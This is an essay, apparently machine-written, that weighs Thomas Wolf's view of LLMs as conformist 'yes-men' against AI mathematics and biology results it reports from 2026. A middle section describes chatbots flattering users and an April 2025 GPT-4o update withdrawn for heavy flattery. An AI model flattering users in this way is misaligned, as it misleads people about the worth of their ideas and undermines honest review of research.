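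Amodei appears never to have answered Wolf in public, and he kept to his forecast. In August 2026, during an argument about regulation, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He accepted the blame for that, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He was describing what AI companies had achieved so far, not withdrawing the forecast.

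### Asking as the hard part

Wolf repeated his argument several times in 2025 and strengthened parts of it. In a June interview with Fortune, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* (Nolan, 2025), he said, "In science, asking the question is the hard part, it's not finding the answer." He added that the answer is often quite obvious once someone has asked the question, and that models are "very bad at asking great questions".

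Science sometimes works that way, but Einstein's own career includes a large exception. In 1907 he asked what gravity would be like for a person in free fall. He needed another eight years, and a lot of mathematics he had to learn from a friend, to reach the equations of general relativity. A machine that could only answer questions would have saved him most of that time.

Wolf spoke the same month at a London conference with Bonnie Kruft, a deputy director of Microsoft's AI for Science group. He applied his comparison with games to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Newcomer's *Novelty and Discovery* (2025), he said that it explores what is possible but "it's not really inventing a new way to play". Kruft put more emphasis on the value of such exploration. She said AI can search very large datasets for new patterns, while researchers who keep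 repeating the same operation will find "the same molecules that we've always been looking for". She also expected people to steer the work for now. Her point suggests that a model without originality can still help people be original by showing them something to ask about.

### Likely words and unlikely discoveries

Wolf told Nolan he thought LLMs conform because models "are just trying to predict the most likely thing", whereas the big cases of discovery and art require the most interesting thing. He made the point more sharply in an October 2025 CNBC interview, which Newsio republished as *Why current AI models won’t make scientific breakthroughs*, saying that a scientist is trying to predict something "surprisingly unlikely, but actually is true".

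The argument is incomplete because a model can express unlikely ideas in likely words. An LLM gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the text before it. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If each word in a 20-word sentence had a 50% chance of coming next, the chance of that exact sentence was about one in a million, so a model routinely writes new sentences out of likely words. The earlier text can also make a strange conclusion likely. If a prompt contains pieces of bacterial DNA beside identical pieces from viruses, the word "immunity" becomes much more likely.

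Wolf still has a point about ideas that nearly every text rejects, because a model trained on those texts will rarely propose them. But a model can still produce a rare idea if it makes enough attempts, and Amodei imagined millions of copies working. Suppose a model proposes the right unorthodox idea in an average of one in 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that 1,000 attempts all miss it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. So 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of including the idea, and 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance.

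In practice, attempts by one model aren't fully independent, because its copies share the same blind spots. If the true chance of an attempt producing the right idea is one in a billion, 1,000 attempts hardly help. Even when sampling does produce the right idea, somebody has to pick it out from the wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer always accepts the right idea and wrongly accepts only 1% of the others. Given one right idea and 999 wrong ones, the reviewer would accept about 11, ten of them wrong. A laboratory could test 11 ideas, but if the reviewer wrongly accepted 20%, it would have to test about 200.

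The difficulty therefore varies by field. A computer can check a formal proof almost without error. DeepMind's FunSearch, launched in 2023, relied on similar checking. An LLM wrote many short programs, a second program scored them, and the LLM used the best ones to write more. Most of science has no such automatic scoring. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist complains that the successes of several automated research systems look "a bit forced", because the developers run hundreds or thousands of trials "and define the best one as interesting".

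Wolf's favorite example shows how long it can take for a correct idea to be recognized. About 1,800 years before Copernicus, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun. The idea was available to astronomers throughout, but most had what looked like good reasons to reject it. If the Earth moved, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift over the year, and nobody could measure such a shift until 1838.

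### What reward changes

By 2025, next-word prediction was also only the first stage in training the leading models. In the later stage that produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed ones less so. For example, if the standard method fails in 99 of 100 attempts and an odd substitution works in the other, the substitution becomes the model's usual choice after enough training. The model's likely output is then closer to what has worked before than to what a typical author would write next. Wolf had reason to know this, since his colleagues on Open-R1 were publicly rebuilding that kind of training.

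This answers the next-word argument as he stated it, but not his older argument about incentives. The model has to produce a success by chance at least once before training can reinforce it. Checking its work also requires a known answer or a reliable test, so the method trains models to solve set problems, as the exams in Wolf's essay trained students to do. It may also make the models' attempts less varied, because those that don't earn the reward become rarer, including any that contained a good question. Litt's phrase "unclear rewards" describes this limitation better than the next-word argument does.

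### Flattery and the co-pilot

Wolf also complained to CNBC that chatbots tend to agree with their users and tell them what a great question they have asked. Siegler had likewise written that chatbots were almost always positive about his ideas. He said he would love to have one tell him that an idea was stupid, but he doubted that they could, because it would take an actual opinion.

A simpler explanation for the flattery is that developers train models toward answers that people rate highly, and people like praise. Developers can therefore adjust it, as Mowshowitz had argued. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Milder flattery is harder to remove because users who enjoy it don't complain.

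Flattery may be the more damaging to science of the two faults Wolf describes. More attempts can make up for a model that rarely produces unusual ideas, but they don't help if the model praises every idea. Such a model would be bad at reviewing the pile of 1,000 and at helping a researcher who is attached to a bad hypothesis.

Wolf told CNBC that AI tools would probably become a sort of "co-pilot for a scientist" and help people generate new ideas. Siegler had imagined something similar, an endless supply of "fresh eyes" for people who are stuck, and thought its value would be almost impossible to overstate. If Mowshowitz is right about how scientists spend their time, a co-pilot could speed up research a great deal, so Wolf's prediction is less gloomy than the phrase "yes-men on servers" suggests. CNBC also named two startups, Lila Sciences and FutureHouse, that were already aiming for AI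 to make the breakthroughs itself.

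## What AI did in science in 2026, set against Wolf's claims

Wolf's essay suggests three questions about any AI result in science: who posed the problem, whether the answer went against what experts expected, and whether it opened a new line of research. Most AI results of 2026 fall somewhere between a student's perfect exam, which would do well on none of these, and Copernicus's work, which would do well on all three. The best known are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line, so people argue more about what the answers mean than about whether they are right.

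### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbors and each pair involves two points.

A larger unit works better. If the unit is five grid spacings, each point away from the edges has 12 neighbors at that distance, because a step of 3 across and 4 up is also 5 long. This gives about 6n pairs. If the unit is 65 spacings, each such point has 36 neighbors at that distance, which gives about 18n pairs. By choosing better units as the grid grew, Erdős made the total grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, he thought that for every fixed ε above zero, the total would be below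 n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the exact result: for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. If ε were 0.01, the average number of neighbors per point would grow tenfold each time the number of points grew by a factor of 10^100. That growth is very slow, but it would eventually overtake the growth in Erdős's grids.

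Erdős posed the problem, and Lijie Chen, an OpenAI researcher, gave it to the model. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption* reports that the answer contradicted many mathematicians' belief that Erdős's grids were about as good as possible.

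It's less clear that the disproof opened a new line of research. The full problem remains open, because the best upper bound on the total's growth is still n^(4/3), which dates from the 1980s. Mathematicians can now look for the true exponent between the two bounds, but that is still Erdős's question. Litt, who had thought most mathematical research routine, called the disproof the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported.

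### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second case went against an assumption that hundreds of papers had used. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that 许 (2026) explains with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred have more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems, such as scheduling and chip design, can be rewritten in this form.

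Researchers had found algorithms much faster than trying every setting, but their worst-case running time still doubled whenever the puzzle grew by some fixed number of switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this would be true of any algorithm. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n switches.

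On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the main part of the algorithm's running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the larger the puzzle, the more extra switches it takes to double the time.

Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". That is very roughly 10 million words.

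People had posed this problem too. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, the stronger version of ETH, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove it soon. The AI results refuted both versions. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the refutation the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, according to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). Bubeck has an interest in his employer's success, but Fortnow's forecast suggests that the surprise was real.

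The refutation has also led to new work. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Ryan Williams of MIT recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to study the argument that refuted their hypothesis. Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. They plan a working group, an online review and a meeting in 2027.

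Researchers now have many new questions to answer. They had used ETH to show, for example, that no algorithm for finding a group of k mutual friends in a large network could do much better than trying every group of k people. Fortnow pointed out that such conclusions may still be true even though the assumption behind them is false. Each now needs a new proof, or a faster algorithm that would disprove it. Wolf would presumably count that as opening a field, although the questions came from people working out the consequences.

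OpenAI's work has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates from the OpenAI paper's settings that its best algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. He concludes that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input a computer could hold. It also gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

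### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run LLMs. The method taught in school takes about n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller ones, so repeating his method at every level lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it to just above 2.37, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026).

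The exponent of matrix multiplication can't be less than 2, because even writing down the answer takes n^2 steps. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, an old conjecture under which multiplying two large matrices would take hardly longer than writing them out. In early October OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes the conjecture.

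For grids with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion steps, an exponent of 9/4 gives a billion, and an exponent of 2 would have given 100 million. Constant factors matter a great deal in practice, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast a real program would run.

People again chose the question, and again many of them had expected a different answer. But the result mostly closes a line of research, since nobody needs to look for a better exponent. The method may matter more than the number, because proving that no clever algorithm exists is notoriously difficult, and the best general lower bounds for this problem had been small multiples of n^2. If the technique works on other problems, it could start a field. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) already presents the October method with an explicit algorithm,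 but that is work on the old question.

### Obedience and surprise

In mathematics, AI models overturned what experts believed three times in seven months, although Wolf had compared them to obedient students and said they would not. He wrongly assumed that a system must be rebellious to reach an unorthodox answer. A model told to settle a conjecture can try to prove it, fail, and look for a counterexample, and none of this requires it to challenge the experts. If the counterexample passes the checker, the experts were wrong. Copernicus had no checker, and he had to give up a picture of the world that his colleagues took for granted. ETH was presented as a hypothesis from the start, so contradicting it took less nerve.

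These cases are also a selection from the year's results. Anthropic's November proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, confirmed what most mathematicians believed. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, which also confirmed the prevailing belief. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described the conjecture as long considered a "warmup" for P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That problem remains open, and Fortnow advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

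OpenAI's project fits Wolf's picture of an exam, because the model was given the questions and didn't come up with them. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, under 10% of those it had given its AI, which implies a list of more than 3,700. The problems were extraordinarily hard, so failing to solve most of them was no disgrace.

The contents of the proofs are harder to fit with Wolf's claims. One of the 372 problems is to find the fewest colors needed to paint every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. Mathematicians had long known that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs five colors. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five, he assumed that its model had searched for a bigger network.

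The model instead proved that if any five-coloring exists, then so does one that is "weak measurable", a technical form of regularity, and that no coloring of that kind is possible. Mathematicians had studied measurable colorings for decades, but they hadn't used them to settle the question for all colorings. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, called it a clear case where searching had reached its limits and OpenAI found a new approach.

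To get there, the model had to ask whether every five-coloring could be replaced with a regular one, a good question that apparently nobody had given it. A long proof contains many such questions, so even an AI that only answers people's questions has to come up with smaller ones of its own. Wolf's distinction holds for the original problem but is less clear for the smaller questions within the proof.

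OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looked stranger still. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximate answers than known methods give is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward proving it for much of her career, and her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions to OpenAI's proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She thought the paper was horribly written, and found at its center a "completely new bizarre code" that she called "alien craziness". If the proof had only filled gaps between familiar ideas, it shouldn't have felt alien to someone who knows the area that well. She also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out, which is close to the co-pilot Wolf had predicted.

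### The CRISPR-like system

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so the main example from 2026 is harder to judge. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Their combined search time was nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, without accounting for how much faster agents read.

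Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

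If Mestre is right about the guidance, people posed this problem as well. Otherwise, the agents may have noticed something that nobody had told them to look for, which would be better evidence against Wolf than any of the proofs. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a full record of the instructions. The Copenhagen work shows that human researchers could have made the discovery at the time, just as they could have found the match between CRISPR and viruses in 2005.

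The find did not overturn any established belief, and as of early October nobody knew what the system does. It is closer to the 1987 report of the CRISPR repeats than to Mojica's question about their purpose. A new line of research depends on a good question about the system's purpose, whether it comes from a person or a model.

### How scientists used AI

Wolf's worry about conformity also applies to science as a whole, even if individual models are inventive. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) studied this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature. They used a language model to identify research that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels, on a measure that accounts for both missed papers and false alarms.

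Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work. The four researchers think AI draws people toward areas that already have plenty of data. Scientists with a new tool can publish soonest in those areas.

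This is manifold filling by whole professions, and it supports Wolf better than any evidence about the models' abilities. The career figures are weaker evidence, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first and would have done well anyway. The study also measures how scientists used AI, not what the newest models can do. Its papers go back to well before LLMs, and much of the AI in them was specialized software for jobs such as classifying images. A model that can suggest topics might widen the range of research again, or lead everyone who consults it to choose the same new topic.

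### Models that know only the past

Wolf had asked for a test of whether a model without knowledge of a discovery begins to ask the right questions. Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which a model is trained only on what was known in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

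The 1911 cutoff makes this a different test from Wolf's. By then Einstein had published special relativity and his idea about free fall, and had predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Astronomers had also known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. The training data would therefore already contain the question and several good hints, and the model would have to find the answer, which Wolf says AI is good at. To test whether a model can come up with the question, a developer would have to end the training data before 1905, or at least before 1907.

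Hassabis's version has the advantage that a tester can check the model's answer against known results. The correct theory predicts twice the bending of starlight that Einstein calculated in 1911 and accounts for the extra shift in Mercury's orbit, so nobody would have to judge whether the model's questions were profound.

A harder problem is the shortage of old text. Researchers including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth at the University of Zurich have trained the Ranke-4B models on historical documents, with the earliest cutoff at 1913. They built the models to study how people of the time wrote and thought, not to test whether AI can make discoveries. Each model has 4 billion parameters and learned from about 80 billion tokens, whereas FineWeb alone has nearly 190 times as many tokens. If a model of that size failed to find general relativity, that would probably be because it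 wasn't very capable, so the failure wouldn't affect Wolf's argument. A success would be much more informative, provided that the training data included no later text, such as a modern editor's preface to an old physics book.

### Wolf's side of the work

Hugging Face has built its own AI for physics research, Physics-Intern, whose name fits the assistant's role that Wolf expected AI to play. The company tested it on CritPt, a benchmark of 71 unpublished challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote to resemble small research projects. Leading LLMs solved fewer than 6% of the challenges without tools when the benchmark appeared in 2025. The problems are closer to a physicist's daily work than those in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but each still has an answer that a program can check. Wolf's company, like others, is therefore measuring progress partly with the kind of test he criticized, because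 such tests are practical to grade.

Wolf appears not to have publicly revisited *The Einstein AI model* in 2026. His October 2025 CNBC interview came before all of these results.
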